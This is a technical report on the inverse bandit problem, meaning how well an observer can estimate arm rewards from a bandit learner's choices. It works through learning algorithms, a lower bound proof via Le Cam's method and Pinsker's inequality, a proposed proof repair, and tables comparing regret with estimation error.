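# Estimating Rewards from a Bandit Learner's Choices: Lower Bounds and the Trade-off with Exploration

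## Bandit learners and the observer who sees only their choices

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice among options whose average rewards the chooser does not know. It is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing a row of machines that pay at different rates can find the best one only by playing, and loses expected winnings with every coin put into a worse one. The same problem arises whenever a trial both earns a reward and yields information. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) mention tuning large machine-learning systems and searching for charging protocols that make batteries last. Engineers use standard bandit algorithms for both.

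Most bandit theory concerns the gambler, but the inverse question concerns someone watching the gambler. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) imagine two friends at a casino. One friend, the learner, plays the machines using a sensible strategy, while the other, the observer, sees which machines the friend chooses but not the payouts. The learner may be a person or an algorithm. Petriconi and colleagues ask what the observer can infer about the learner's beliefs, while Guo and colleagues ask what the observer can infer about the machines themselves.

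If an algorithm has already searched through a set of battery protocols, a researcher might be able to estimate how good each one is from the record of which protocols it tried and when, without running the experiments again. Human choices raise the same issue. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film service whose user samples several genres before finding out that they like thrillers best. A service that treated every early pick as a settled preference would misjudge that user's taste.

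### A two-armed example

Suppose there are two machines, or arms, and each pays one unit or nothing. Arm 1 pays with probability 0.6 and arm 2 with probability 0.4, so their mean rewards are μ_1 = 0.6 and μ_2 = 0.4. The gap of an arm is the difference between the best mean, μ* = 0.6, and its own mean, Δ_i = μ* − μ_i, so arm 1 has a gap of zero and arm 2 a gap of 0.2. The learner knows none of these numbers. In each of T rounds, it pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. The pull count n_i is the number of times it has pulled arm i so far.

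Say that over 1,000 rounds the learner pulls arm 1 on 900 occasions and arm 2 on 100. It can expect 900 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.4 = 580 units. A gambler who knew the means would have stayed on arm 1 and expected 600. The shortfall of 20 units is the learner's regret, and there is a quicker way to reach it: multiply the gap by the pull count, 0.2 × 100. With more arms one adds up the products,

regret = Σ_i Δ_i · E[n_i],

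where E[n_i] is the expected pull count, averaged over the luck of the rewards and any randomness in the learner's choices. Regret is therefore a weighted count of exploration, in which each pull of a worse arm weighs as much as it costs.

A learner that alternated between the two arms forever would lose 0.1 units per round on average, and its regret would grow in proportion to T. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. (Guo and colleagues require this with a probability that tends to one, while Petriconi and colleagues require it of the expected regret, but the difference seldom matters here.) Such a learner can still have regret. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, recall the classical result that every bandit strategy has expected regret of at least order log T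 on some set of arms. Even a very good learner keeps trying worse arms to gain information, and the observer can use those choices to estimate the rewards.

### The inverse bandit problem

In 2019, Chan and colleagues used the phrase "inverse bandit" for the problem of inferring what a person values from the arms they pull while they are still learning what they value. Guo and colleagues treated it as a statistical estimation problem with guarantees on the error. The input is the sequence of choices I_1, I_2, …, I_T, where I_t is the arm the learner pulled in round t. The output is an estimate μ̂_i of the mean reward of each arm other than the best one. The error for arm i is E|μ̂_i − μ_i|, the expected distance between the estimate and the true mean. Guo and colleagues judge the error separately for each arm, which is a strict standard because an accurate estimate for one arm cannot make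 up for a poor estimate for another.

In the two-armed example, the observer would see a single string of T choices, such as 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, ..., and would have to produce a number close to 0.4 from it. The observer cannot rerun the learner or average over many learners, so only a longer record can improve the estimate. Guo and colleagues also assume that the observer knows which algorithm produced the record. This is a strong assumption if the learner is a person, but a fair one if it is a laboratory that chose its search algorithm from a textbook.

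Guo and colleagues also give the observer the value of μ*, but not which arm attains it. The observer needs this value to estimate the means because the choices of a learner that works by comparing arms don't reveal the overall level of the rewards. Suppose the casino pays an extra 0.3 units on every pull, whichever arm the learner chooses, so the means become 0.9 and 0.7. Every average the learner computes rises by 0.3, but the differences between the averages stay the same, so the learner makes exactly the same choices as before. The observer's record is therefore the same in both casinos. Guo and colleagues note that the observer can instead do without μ* and estimate the gaps. The two versions are equivalent because μ_2 = μ* − Δ_2, so with μ* fixed, an error of 0.05 in the gap is an error of 0.05 in the mean.

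Estimating the gaps between the arms' rewards is much harder than ranking the arms. Guo and colleagues note that one can rank the arms by pull count, because any decent learner pulls better arms more often. If three arms are pulled 850, 100 and 50 times, their order is clear. But the third arm could be twice as bad as the second or only slightly worse, and both could be nearly as good as the first. The observer cannot tell from the counts without knowing how the learner turns a difference in rewards into a difference in pulls.

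### Why an expert's choices reveal so little

Now suppose the learner had finished learning before the observer arrived, so the observer sees only choices of arm 1. These choices are equally consistent with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.59, or 0.6 and 0. The observer can tell which arm the learner believes is best but has no evidence about the size of the gap, and a record ten times as long would not help.

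This is the bandit form of an old difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover an agent's reward function (the rule that assigns a reward to each action in each situation) from the agent's behaviour. Work in that field usually assumes that the agent already acts optimally, or close to it. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning from a Learner* that, under this assumption, infinitely many reward functions explain what the agent does. One of them assigns zero reward to everything, which makes any behaviour optimal. Statisticians call it a failure of identifiability when different values of an unknown quantity produce the same data. The unknown level of the rewards is a mild case, because knowing a single number, μ*, resolves it. The failure in the expert's record is much worse, because resolving it would require knowing the gap of every worse arm, which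 is everything the observer wanted to find out.

Allowing the expert to make mistakes helps an observer estimate the gap between rewards only if the probability of a mistake depends on that gap. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that knows the rewards but has some small probability of picking a worse arm. If that probability is the same however much worse the arm is, a gap of 0.2 and a gap of 0.02 produce mistakes equally often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study Boltzmann rationality, a model in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its reward, so larger mistakes are rarer. The observer can then estimate the gap from the choice frequencies, but only by relying on the assumed link between reward and error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also stress that the model by itself describes an inability to pick the best action, not a process of learning.

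The alternative is to start watching earlier. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, an early statement of the inverse reinforcement learning problem, Russell (1998) asked whether an observer could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning" (as quoted by Guo and colleagues). A learner that does not yet know the means has to try arm 2 and eventually give up on it, at a time that depends on the rewards it has given. An arm with a mean of 0.2 looks hopeless sooner than one with a mean of 0.4, so the timing of the last few pulls is evidence about the gap. Chan and colleagues note that a noisy expert's pulls are independent draws from one fixed distribution, whereas a learner's distribution over arms shifts as rewards come in. This shift complicates the mathematics, but it also provides the information about the rewards.

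Once a learner has concentrated on a single arm, its behaviour is close to deterministic, and Petriconi and colleagues note that many different reward gaps then lead to practically the same behaviour. A successful learner therefore stops revealing much about the gaps, like an expert who always picks the best arm.

Several groups have extended Russell's question from bandits to agents whose actions affect which state comes next. Jacq and colleagues recover rewards from the successive improvements in a learner's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the learner makes gradient updates, which change its policy in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Their example is a driver on an unfamiliar circuit, who gets into dangerous situations that an expert would never enter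 and so shows which ones to avoid. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, also assume gradient updates but fit the reward with a neural network, so it need not be a weighted sum of features chosen beforehand.

### How four learners choose

The rule that produced a record affects what the observer can infer from it. Four rules matter most for the inverse problem. The figures below use the two-armed example with T = 1,000,000 rounds and assume that each arm's average reward equals its true mean, though real averages only approach it.

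Explore-then-commit is the simplest. The learner pulls arms at random for a number of rounds of order T^(2/3), here about 10,000, and then pulls the arm with the highest average for the remaining rounds. Arm 2 gets about 5,000 pulls during exploration, which adds 1,000 units of regret, and none afterwards. The regret grows like T^(2/3), so this is a no-regret learner, but its schedule doesn't depend on the gap between the arms.

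The next two rules rest on a confidence width, a margin of uncertainty that the learner attaches to an arm's average reward. An average over 10 pulls could easily be far from the true mean, and an average over 10,000 pulls could not, so the width shrinks as the pull count n rises. Guo and colleagues use

C = √(2(T^α − 1)/(αn)),

where the exploration parameter α is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. At α = 0 the formula would divide zero by zero, and one takes the limit instead. Since (T^α − 1)/α tends to log T (the natural logarithm) as α tends to 0, the width becomes √(2 log T / n), which is the usual choice in the bandit literature. Larger values of α inflate the width and make the learner explore for longer. After 1,000 pulls in a game of a million rounds the width is about 0.17 at α = 0 and about 0.49 at α = 0.25. In either case, four times as many pulls halve it. With either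 of the two rules that follow, regret grows like log T at α = 0 and like T^α above it. Guo and colleagues introduced α for exactly this purpose, as a dial that varies the amount of exploration smoothly.

Successive elimination keeps a list of remaining arms and pulls each of them once per epoch. Each remaining arm's pull count therefore equals the number of epochs so far, and all of them have the same confidence width. After each epoch, the learner removes any arm whose average is at least two confidence widths below the highest average. When one arm is left, the learner pulls it until the end, so exploration stops abruptly. In the example, the learner keeps arm 2 until two confidence widths have shrunk to 0.2, which takes about 2,760 pulls at α = 0. Exploration ends sooner when the gap between the means is larger. If arm 2's mean had been 0.2, the learner would have removed it after about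 690 pulls. With the original mean and α = 0.25, removing arm 2 would take about 24,500 pulls.

The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) has no such break, and no single round marks the end of exploration. In every round the learner gives each arm a score, the arm's average reward plus its confidence width, and pulls the arm with the highest score. An untried arm has an infinite width, so each arm gets at least one pull. After that the learner mostly pulls arm 1, but each pull narrows arm 1's width and lowers its score a little, and from time to time the score slips below that of arm 2. The learner then pulls arm 2, which narrows that arm's width. These returns to arm 2 become rarer over time. In the example, the two scores balance at about 660 pulls of arm 2 by the end of the million rounds, compared with about 170 if arm 2's mean had been 0.2.

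UCB also shows which changes in the rewards affect the learner's choices. Adding 0.3 to the reward from every pull raises both scores by 0.3 and does not change the learner's choices. If the casino halved every payout, the gap would fall to 0.1, but the widths would stay the same because they depend only on T, α and the pull counts. The learner would then go back to arm 2 far more often. An observer who knows the formula for the width can therefore use it to measure gaps. Guo and colleagues base their estimators for elimination and UCB on this.

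In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the learner holds a probability distribution over the possible mean of each arm and updates it by Bayes' rule after every reward. In each round it draws one value from each arm's distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Petriconi and colleagues recall that the probability of pulling an arm therefore equals the probability, under the learner's current beliefs, that this arm is the best. If its beliefs about the means of arms 1 and 2 are independent bell curves centred on 0.6 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, it pulls arm 2 with a probability of about 8 per cent. Once more data have reduced both standard deviations to 0.05, that probability is about 0.2 per cent. Two Thompson learners with identical beliefs may pull different arms in the same round, so a single choice is weaker evidence of the learner's beliefs than it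 is under UCB.

### How to measure whether two bandits look alike

The inverse problem is hard to the extent that different sets of means lead to similar records. Measuring this similarity requires a distance between probability distributions, and this field mostly uses two.

The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

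TV(P, Q) = sup_A |P(A) − Q(A)|,

where A ranges over all events and "sup" means the largest value, or the limit of the values if there is no largest. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same outcome. Sivakumar and colleagues use it to bound how far a learner's policy can move between one update and the next.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how strongly data from P count, on average, as evidence against Q:

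KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. It is zero when P and Q are the same. It has no upper limit, and its value can change when P and Q trade places.

Coin P lands heads with probability 0.4, and coin Q is fair. The probability of heads differs by 0.1 between them, and no event differs by more, so the total variation distance is 0.1. If somebody picks one of the two coins at random and tosses it once, an observer's best guess is Q after heads and P after tails. This guess is right with probability 0.55, which is one half plus half the total variation distance. The KL divergence of P from Q is 0.4 log(0.4/0.5) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.0201, and that of Q from P is about 0.0204.

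The two measures grow differently with repeated tosses. For two independent tosses, the total variation distance rises only from 0.1 to 0.11, and no simple rule gives its value for more tosses. The KL divergence exactly doubles with two tosses and is a hundred times as large with a hundred. In a bandit, each pull of arm 2 is another toss of that arm's coin, so the evidence for distinguishing a mean of 0.4 from 0.5 grows in proportion to the pull count. That count sets Guo and colleagues' lower bound on the observer's error.

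## The lower bound and its proof

Guo and colleagues prove a lower bound that holds for every learning algorithm and every estimation method.

An instance is a bandit with a particular mean for each arm. The theorem concerns instances with Bernoulli arms, which pay one unit or nothing as in the casino example, and with every mean between 1/4 and 3/4. Take any such instance M, any learner, and any arm i other than the best. Write N for E[n_i], the expected pull count of arm i on M. Then there is a second instance M′, in which arm i has a different mean μ_i′, such that every estimator satisfies

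max( E|μ̂_i − μ_i| on M, E|μ̂_i − μ_i′| on M′ ) ≥ (1/16) · min(1/√N, 1).

This holds even if the observer knows μ* and the learner's algorithm. The second instance depends on M, the arm and N, but not on the estimator, so the same pair of instances works against every estimator.

In the two-armed example with 100 expected pulls of arm 2, the right-hand side is 0.00625, so any method the observer uses has an expected error of at least that much for either the original means or the nearby alternative. The learner would have to pull arm 2 four times as often to halve this lower bound. The numbers of rounds and arms affect the bound only through N, because pulling one arm gives no evidence about another. The bound is therefore high when the learner has very little regret.

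### Why the bound needs two instances

An estimator that ignores the record and always returns 0.4 has zero error in the two-armed example, so no positive lower bound can hold for every estimator on a single instance. Taking the maximum over M and M′ also includes an instance where the mean is not 0.4, and the constant estimator does badly there.

Petriconi and colleagues quote the bound in a shorter form, for one instance and without the maximum. Taken literally, the short form is false because the constant estimator violates it, so it is best read as an abbreviation of the full theorem.

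Lower bounds on regret raise the same difficulty, because a strategy that always pulls arm 1 has no regret when arm 1 is the best. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2018) distinguishes two ways of dealing with it. Some bounds show that every strategy does badly on one well-chosen, difficult bandit. Others cover every bandit, but only for strategies that meet a mild condition, such as pulling the best arm at least as often as a purely random player would. Guo and colleagues' theorem lies between the two. It covers every instance M in the permitted range and places no condition on the estimator, but it does not determine whether the large error occurs on M or on its neighbour.

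### From estimating a mean to telling two instances apart

The proof starts by changing only the mean μ_i to get M′. Guo and colleagues raise μ_i by ε if it is at most 1/2 and lower it by ε otherwise. They choose ε later, but it is never more than 1/4, so the new mean also lies between 1/4 and 3/4. In the running example, the mean of arm 2 rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + ε.

An observer who could estimate arm i accurately on both instances could also tell the instances apart. Le Cam's two-point method, a standard tool of statistics, runs this argument backwards: if the instances are hard to tell apart, the estimate must be poor on at least one of them. Let x be a possible record of choices, with probability P(x) on M and P′(x) on M′. The estimator returns the same number μ̂(x) for this record whichever instance produced it, and one number cannot be close to both means. By the triangle inequality,

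|μ̂(x) − μ_i| + |μ̂(x) − μ_i′| ≥ |μ_i − μ_i′| = ε.

If the two means are 0.40 and 0.43, for example, an estimate of 0.41 misses the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.02.

The next step is to average over records. The larger of the two expected errors is at least half their sum, which is

½ Σ_x [ P(x)·|μ̂(x) − μ_i| + P′(x)·|μ̂(x) − μ_i′| ].

Replacing P(x) and P′(x) by whichever is smaller can only reduce this sum. Both errors then have the same weight, so the triangle inequality applies to each record, and

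larger expected error ≥ (ε/2) · Σ_x min(P(x), P′(x)) = (ε/2) · (1 − TV).

The last equality holds because the probabilities P(x) sum to 1, and the amounts by which P(x) exceeds P′(x) sum to the total variation distance. Subtracting the second sum from the first leaves the sum of the minima, which is the overlap of the two distributions.

The larger expected error is at least ε/2 when both instances produce the same distribution of records (TV = 0), and the bound falls to zero when no record can occur under both (TV = 1). As with the two coins, TV also limits how well anyone can guess which instance produced the record. The probabilities of the two possible mistakes add up to at least 1 − TV. One could also derive a bound from this test by having the observer guess the instance whose mean is nearer to the estimate. A wrong guess then means an error of at least ε/2, but this argument yields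 only (ε/4)(1 − TV). The record-by-record argument above justifies the factor of ε/2 in Guo and colleagues' proof.

### What the choices and rewards together can reveal

It remains to show that TV is small. This is difficult because each choice in the record depends on the rewards before it, so the choices are not independent, and the number of pulls of arm i is random. For a rule such as UCB, there is no simple formula for the probability of a given sequence of choices.

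Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by supposing that the observer sees the rewards as well as the choices. Any event defined by the choices is also an event in this fuller record, so the total variation distance for the choices alone cannot exceed the distance for choices and rewards together. An upper bound on the distance for the full record therefore also applies to the choices alone.

For the fuller record the calculation is short. The probability of a sequence I_1, r_1, …, I_T, r_T is a product of two kinds of factor. One is the probability that the learner picks arm I_t after the history so far, and the other is the probability that this arm then pays r_t. Now divide the probability on M by the probability on M′. The learner does not know the means and acts only on the history, so after the same history it picks the same arm with the same probability on both instances. All of the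 learner's factors cancel. The payout factors of the unchanged arms cancel too, which leaves

P(record) / P′(record) = Π f_i(r_t) / f_i′(r_t),

where the product runs over the pulls of arm i, and f_i(r) and f_i′(r) are the probabilities that arm i pays r on M and on M′.

Suppose that in a record of five rounds the learner pulls arm 2 twice, and the arm gives a reward of 0 the first time and 1 the second. If the mean reward of arm 2 is 0.40 on M and 0.43 on M′, the ratio is (0.60/0.57) × (0.40/0.43), or about 0.98. The ratio is the same whether the learner used UCB, Thompson sampling or a coin toss in every round, as long as the rule could have produced that record.

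The learner pulls arm 2 more often in the instance where that arm is better. This difference arises only because the rewards differ, so an observer who already has the rewards gains no further information from the learner's choices. The learner's rule therefore does not appear in the lower bound. It still matters a great deal when designing an estimator, because an observer without the rewards has only the learner's choices as evidence.

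The KL divergence between the two full records is the average, on M, of the logarithm of this ratio. Every pull of arm i adds one term to the logarithm. The learner decides to pull before it sees the reward, so the expected value of each term is the KL divergence of a single pull, whatever has happened up to then. Adding up the terms gives

KL(full record) = N · KL(one pull of arm i).

The number of terms is random, so the proof uses Wald's lemma, a classical result on sums of random length. The divergence is an expectation under M, so the theorem uses the expected number of pulls under M rather than M′.

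Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, proved the general version on which Guo and colleagues rely. For any two instances and any event A in the full record,

Σ_a E[n_a] · KL(arm a on M ‖ arm a on M′) ≥ d(P(A), P′(A)),

where d(p, q) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and one that lands heads with probability q. They wanted to know how many pulls a learner needs in order to identify the best arms with a given confidence. Their result also holds when the record ends at a random time that depends on what has happened so far. An observer who stops watching after seeing enough is therefore subject to the same limit, with the pull count taken at the moment of stopping.

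Garivier and colleagues gave a simpler proof that works round by round. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence after t + 1 rounds is the divergence after t rounds plus the expected divergence of the next round given the history. The next round adds the divergence between the pulled arm's reward distributions on the two instances, which is zero if they are the same. The proof also covers learners that randomise, such as Thompson sampling. They represent the learner's randomness by a fresh random number between 0 and 1 in each round, which adds nothing to the divergence because its distribution is the same on both instances.

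Pinsker's inequality converts the divergence into a total variation distance: TV ≤ √(KL/2). For a single toss of the coins with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5, whose KL divergence is 0.0201, it limits the distance to 0.1003, and the true value is 0.1. For 25 tosses the limit is about 0.50. It has grown fivefold because it rises with the square root of the number of tosses, and this is where the √N in the theorem comes from. In the bandit the inequality becomes

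TV ≤ √( N · KL(one pull) / 2 ).

Kaufmann and colleagues point out this consequence of their lemma but don't use it in their own proofs, because they study tests that are almost always right, and Pinsker's inequality is weak for events with probabilities near 0 or 1. The inequality is strong enough here because Guo and colleagues only have to show that a test between M and M′ is often wrong.

The same plan works for other kinds of bandit. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) bounds how much the full history of actions and rewards can reveal about the unknown parameter of a linear bandit, where a single parameter determines the rewards of all the actions. This bound holds for any algorithm and leads to lower bounds on both estimation error and regret.

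### From one pull to the constant 1/16

The KL divergence of one pull compares two coins, with probabilities p = μ_i and q = μ_i′. Since log y is never more than y − 1, replacing each logarithm in the definition gives

KL ≤ p(p − q)/q − (1 − p)(p − q)/(1 − q) = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)).

The numerator is ε². Because q lies between 1/4 and 3/4, the denominator is at least 3/16, so the divergence is at most (16/3)ε². For the coins with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5, the middle expression is 0.04, about twice the true divergence, so the proof loses some accuracy at this step.

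This step requires the means to stay away from 0 and 1. If arm i never gave a reward on M′, a single reward would prove that the instance was M, and the arm's KL divergence would be infinite. Gaussian rewards avoid this problem. Kaufmann and colleagues give the KL divergence between two Gaussian distributions, which is ε²/(2σ²) when both have standard deviation σ, whatever their means. The rest of the argument then gives a lower bound of σ/(4√N) with no condition on the means.

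For Bernoulli arms, combining the steps gives

larger expected error ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − ε√(8N/3)).

The proof is free to choose ε. If ε is tiny, the two instances are almost impossible to distinguish, but confusing them costs the observer almost nothing. If ε is large, confusion would be costly, but the record shows which instance is the true one. The right-hand side is largest at

ε = √3 / (4√2 · √N) ≈ 0.306/√N,

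where the bracket equals one half. The larger expected error is then at least √3/(16√2) · 1/√N, or about 0.0765/√N. Since 0.0765 is more than 1/16 = 0.0625, this proves the theorem when N is at least 3/2. For smaller N the formula would make ε larger than 1/4, so one sets ε = 1/4 instead. The bracket is still at least one half, and the error is at least (1/8) × (1/2) = 1/16.

With N = 100 in the running example, ε is about 0.031, and M′ gives arm 2 a mean of about 0.431. If someone picked one of the two instances at random, even an observer who saw all the rewards would identify it correctly with probability at most 3/4. The lower bound is 0.0077 before rounding the constant down to 1/16 and 0.00625 after.

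### If the shifted arm becomes the best

The proof has one weak point, which Guo and colleagues do not discuss. The check and repair below are new to this report.

Suppose the two arms have means of 0.42 and 0.40, and the learner pulls arm 2 about 100 times in 200 rounds. The proof again takes ε to be about 0.031 and raises the mean of arm 2 to about 0.431. This makes arm 2 the best arm on M′, so μ* is 0.431 there. An observer who knows μ* can then tell the instances apart without looking at the record. The observer estimates the mean of arm 2 as 0.40 if μ* is 0.42, and as μ* otherwise. The error is zero on both instances, which contradicts the bound. The proof fails here because it assumes that μ* is the same on M and M′.

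The conflict arises when μ_i is at most 1/2 and the gap Δ_i is at most ε. For all but the smallest pull counts, the gap condition means that N is at most about 0.094/Δ_i². With a gap of 0.2, the conflict affects only arms with fewer than three pulls. With a gap of 0.02, the limit is about 234 pulls, so the conflict affects every game of up to 234 rounds.

Proofs of lower bounds on regret deliberately raise a worse arm's mean above the best arm's to create a second instance. A good learner must behave very differently on the two instances, which it can do only if it has pulled that arm often enough to detect the change. A proof for an observer who knows μ* instead needs two instances with the same μ*.

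The repair is to lower the mean of arm i in every case. The best arm then stays the best and μ* stays the same. The gap of arm i grows by exactly ε, so the argument also covers an observer who estimates gaps and does not know μ*. The price is that the lowered mean can fall below 1/4, where each pull reveals more. Let ε be 1/8 or 1/(4√N), whichever is smaller. The new mean is then at least 1/8, the denominator q(1 − q) is at least 7/64, and the divergence of one pull is at most (64/7)ε². The combined inequality becomes

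larger expected error ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − ε√(32N/7)).

If N is at least 4, then ε = 1/(4√N) and the right-hand side is about 0.058/√N. If N is below 4, then ε = 1/8 and the right-hand side is at least 0.0457 · min(1/√N, 1). The theorem therefore holds for every N with 1/22 in place of 1/16.

The loss disappears when N, the expected pull count, is at least 6, because the shift is then small enough to keep q(1 − q) above 1/8. The total variation distance is at most one half, so the error is at least ε/4, which is 1/(16√N). Guo and colleagues' constant is therefore correct for these values of N, however small the gap. In the example with means of 0.42 and 0.40, the repaired M′ lowers arm 2 to 0.375, and the lower bound on the error is 0.00625, as before.

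### An observer who sees the rewards

The observer sees only the learner's choices, but the proof treats the rewards as visible too, because this makes the total variation distance easy to bound. In a remark after the proof, Guo and colleagues conclude that the same lower bound applies to an estimator that has both. The bound therefore limits what anyone, including the learner, can find out about arm i from this game.

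Someone who has the rewards can come fairly close to this limit by averaging the payouts of arm i. For an arm with a mean of 0.4, the average of 100 payouts has an expected absolute error of about 0.039. That is roughly six times the limit of 0.00625, but both shrink in proportion to 1/√N. The table makes the same comparison for the pull counts worked out earlier for UCB and elimination learners over a million rounds. It treats the pull counts as fixed in advance, but a real learner decides how often to pull an arm based on its earlier rewards, and Guo and colleagues point out that this biases the averages.

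| Record of the two-armed example | Pulls of arm 2 | Floor for any observer | Typical error of the average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rounds | 100 | 0.0063 | 0.039 |
| UCB, α = 0, a million rounds | 660 | 0.0024 | 0.015 |
| Elimination, α = 0, a million rounds | 2,760 | 0.0012 | 0.0074 |
| Elimination, α = 0.25, a million rounds | 24,500 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 |

The floor can also be too low because N is an average over possible games. If a learner pulls arm 2 about 200 times in half of all games and never in the other half, N is 100 and the floor is again 0.00625. But half of the games provide no evidence about arm 2, with or without the rewards, so the true error must be far larger.

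The bound rules out an error much below 1/√N for an observer who sees only choices, but it does not guarantee that any estimator can get near that figure. This observer learns about the rewards only through the learner's reactions to them, and a learner can collect thousands of rewards without reacting, for instance by exploring on a schedule fixed in advance. N is then large and the bound is low, although the choices made during exploration carry no information about the means. How close an observer can get to the bound depends on the learner's rule, which cancelled out in the proof.

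## The trade-off between the learner's regret and the observer's error

The lower bound on the observer's error falls as the learner pulls a worse arm more often, but each such pull adds to the learner's regret. With two arms, the regret and the gap between the arms' mean rewards determine how often the learner pulls the worse arm, so one can rewrite the bound in terms of regret.

### Two arms

Pulls of the best arm add nothing to regret, so in a two-armed game all of it comes from arm 2. Writing R for the expected regret, Δ for the gap and N for the expected pull count of arm 2, we have R = Δ·N and hence N = R/Δ. Substituting this into the bound gives

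larger expected error ≥ (1/16) · min(√(Δ/R), 1).

In the running example, the square root is √(0.2/20) = 0.1, which gives the same floor of 0.00625 as before. R and Δ refer to the original instance.

The formula also implies that the learner's regret must be at least Δ/(256e²) for the floor on the observer's error to be as low as e. With a gap of 0.2 and e = 0.001, that is about 781 units. The bound holds for every algorithm, so none can reach this accuracy with less regret.

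Each exploratory pull adds less regret when the arms are nearly equal. A regret of 20 allows 100 pulls of an arm that is worse by 0.2, or 1,000 pulls of an arm that is worse by 0.02.

Guo and colleagues state this result as an informal corollary. They pair it with a bound in the other direction, which shows that their estimators achieve an error of order √(Δ/R) for elimination and UCB learners. The theorem behind this second bound has an extra factor that grows like √log N, which the corollary omits. The factor is about 2.7 at 1,000 pulls, so the two bounds have the same rate but differ somewhat in size.

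### One game at three levels of exploration

Take the arms with means 0.6 and 0.4 again, a game of T = 1,000,000 rounds, and a UCB learner. If each arm's average reward again equals its true mean, the two scores are nearly equal at the end:

0.6 + √(2L/n_1) = 0.4 + √(2L/n_2), with L = (T^α − 1)/α,

where L is log T when α = 0. Rearranging gives the equation for the pull counts:

√(2L/n_2) − √(2L/n_1) = 0.2, with n_1 + n_2 = 1,000,000.

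For α = 0, L is 13.8. Ignoring arm 1's confidence width gives n_2 = 2L/Δ², or 691 pulls. After almost a million pulls, arm 1's width is about 0.005, and including it lowers n_2 to 656. The other two rows of the table are calculated the same way.

| α | L | Pulls of arm 2 | Regret | Floor for any observer | Standard error of the average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8 | 656 | 131 | 0.0024 | 0.019 |
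| 0.15 | 46.3 | 2,107 | 421 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |
| 0.25 | 122.5 | 5,266 | 1,053 | 0.0009 | 0.0068 |

From the first row to the last, regret rises by a factor of eight and the lower bound on the observer's error falls by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Even in the last row, the learner's regret is less than 0.2 per cent of the 600,000 units it could have expected from choosing only arm 1.

The last column gives the standard error, √(0.4 × 0.6/n_2). This is a root-mean-square error, which is about a quarter larger than the expected absolute error used in the previous table. The standard error is 7.8 times the floor in every row, mostly because of slack in the two-instance proof. With a large, fixed number of payouts, no method is appreciably more accurate than the sample average at every mean near the true one, so the real limit is closer to the last column than to the floor.

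### How slowly the floor falls for an efficient learner

In a long game arm 1's width is negligible. The pull count of arm 2 is then about 2L/Δ², and the floor is about

Δ / (16√(2L)).

At α = 0 this is Δ/(16√(2 log T)), which decreases very slowly as T grows. Halving it requires quadrupling log T, which means raising T to the fourth power. A game of a million rounds would have to grow to 10^24 rounds, which would take about 32 million years at one round per nanosecond. The learner would pull arm 2 about 2,760 times in that longer game.

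Standard no-regret learners pull a worse arm only about log T times. The floor on the observer's error still tends to zero, and Guo and colleagues stress that their estimators are consistent even at α = 0. But Petriconi and colleagues note that for the error to fall like a power of T, the learner has to explore more than it otherwise would and incur regret of order T^α. With α = 0.25, the floor eventually falls like T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. With α = 0.15, it takes about 10,000 times as many.

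For a given gap, halving the floor on the observer's error requires four times the regret in all three cases. A higher α only means that the learner incurs that regret sooner. An observer who wants an accurate estimate from a learner with α = 0 therefore gains very little by waiting. Records of several independent games would help more, if the same learner played the same arms afresh each time. Four games of a million rounds each contain about as many pulls of arm 2 as the single game of 10^24 rounds.

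### Arms with larger gaps

A UCB learner soon starts avoiding a clearly bad arm, so the record contains less evidence about how bad it is. The next table varies the gap while keeping α at 0 and the number of rounds at one million.

| Means | Gap | Pulls of arm 2 | Regret | Floor | Floor as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 2,494 | 249 | 0.0013 | 1.25% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 656 | 131 | 0.0024 | 1.22% |
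| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.4 | 168 | 67 | 0.0048 | 1.20% |

Doubling the gap cuts the pull count to about a quarter, which doubles the floor. The ratio of the floor to the gap therefore stays close to 1/(16√(2L)), whatever the gap. The absolute error is largest for the worst arms, so their rewards are the hardest to predict. Judging whether one arm's gap is twice another's depends instead on the relative error, which is about the same for all the arms.

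Guo and colleagues write that the mean squared error must grow nearly linearly with the gap Δ. That fits their corollary if we compare two-armed games with equal regret. In games of equal length, however, the pull count varies as 1/Δ², so the absolute error grows linearly with Δ and the squared error grows like Δ².

### More than two arms

With several suboptimal arms, regret is the sum Σ Δ_i · E[n_i], so different allocations of pulls can give the same regret. For example, if the means are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the gaps of arms 2 and 3 are 0.2 and 0.4. A regret of 40 could then come from 200 pulls of arm 2 and none of arm 3, in which case the lower bound on the observer's error for arm 2 is 0.0044. It could also come from 100 pulls of arm 3 and none of arm 2, which gives a bound of 0.0625, or from 100 pulls of arm 2 and 50 of arm 3, which gives 0.00625.

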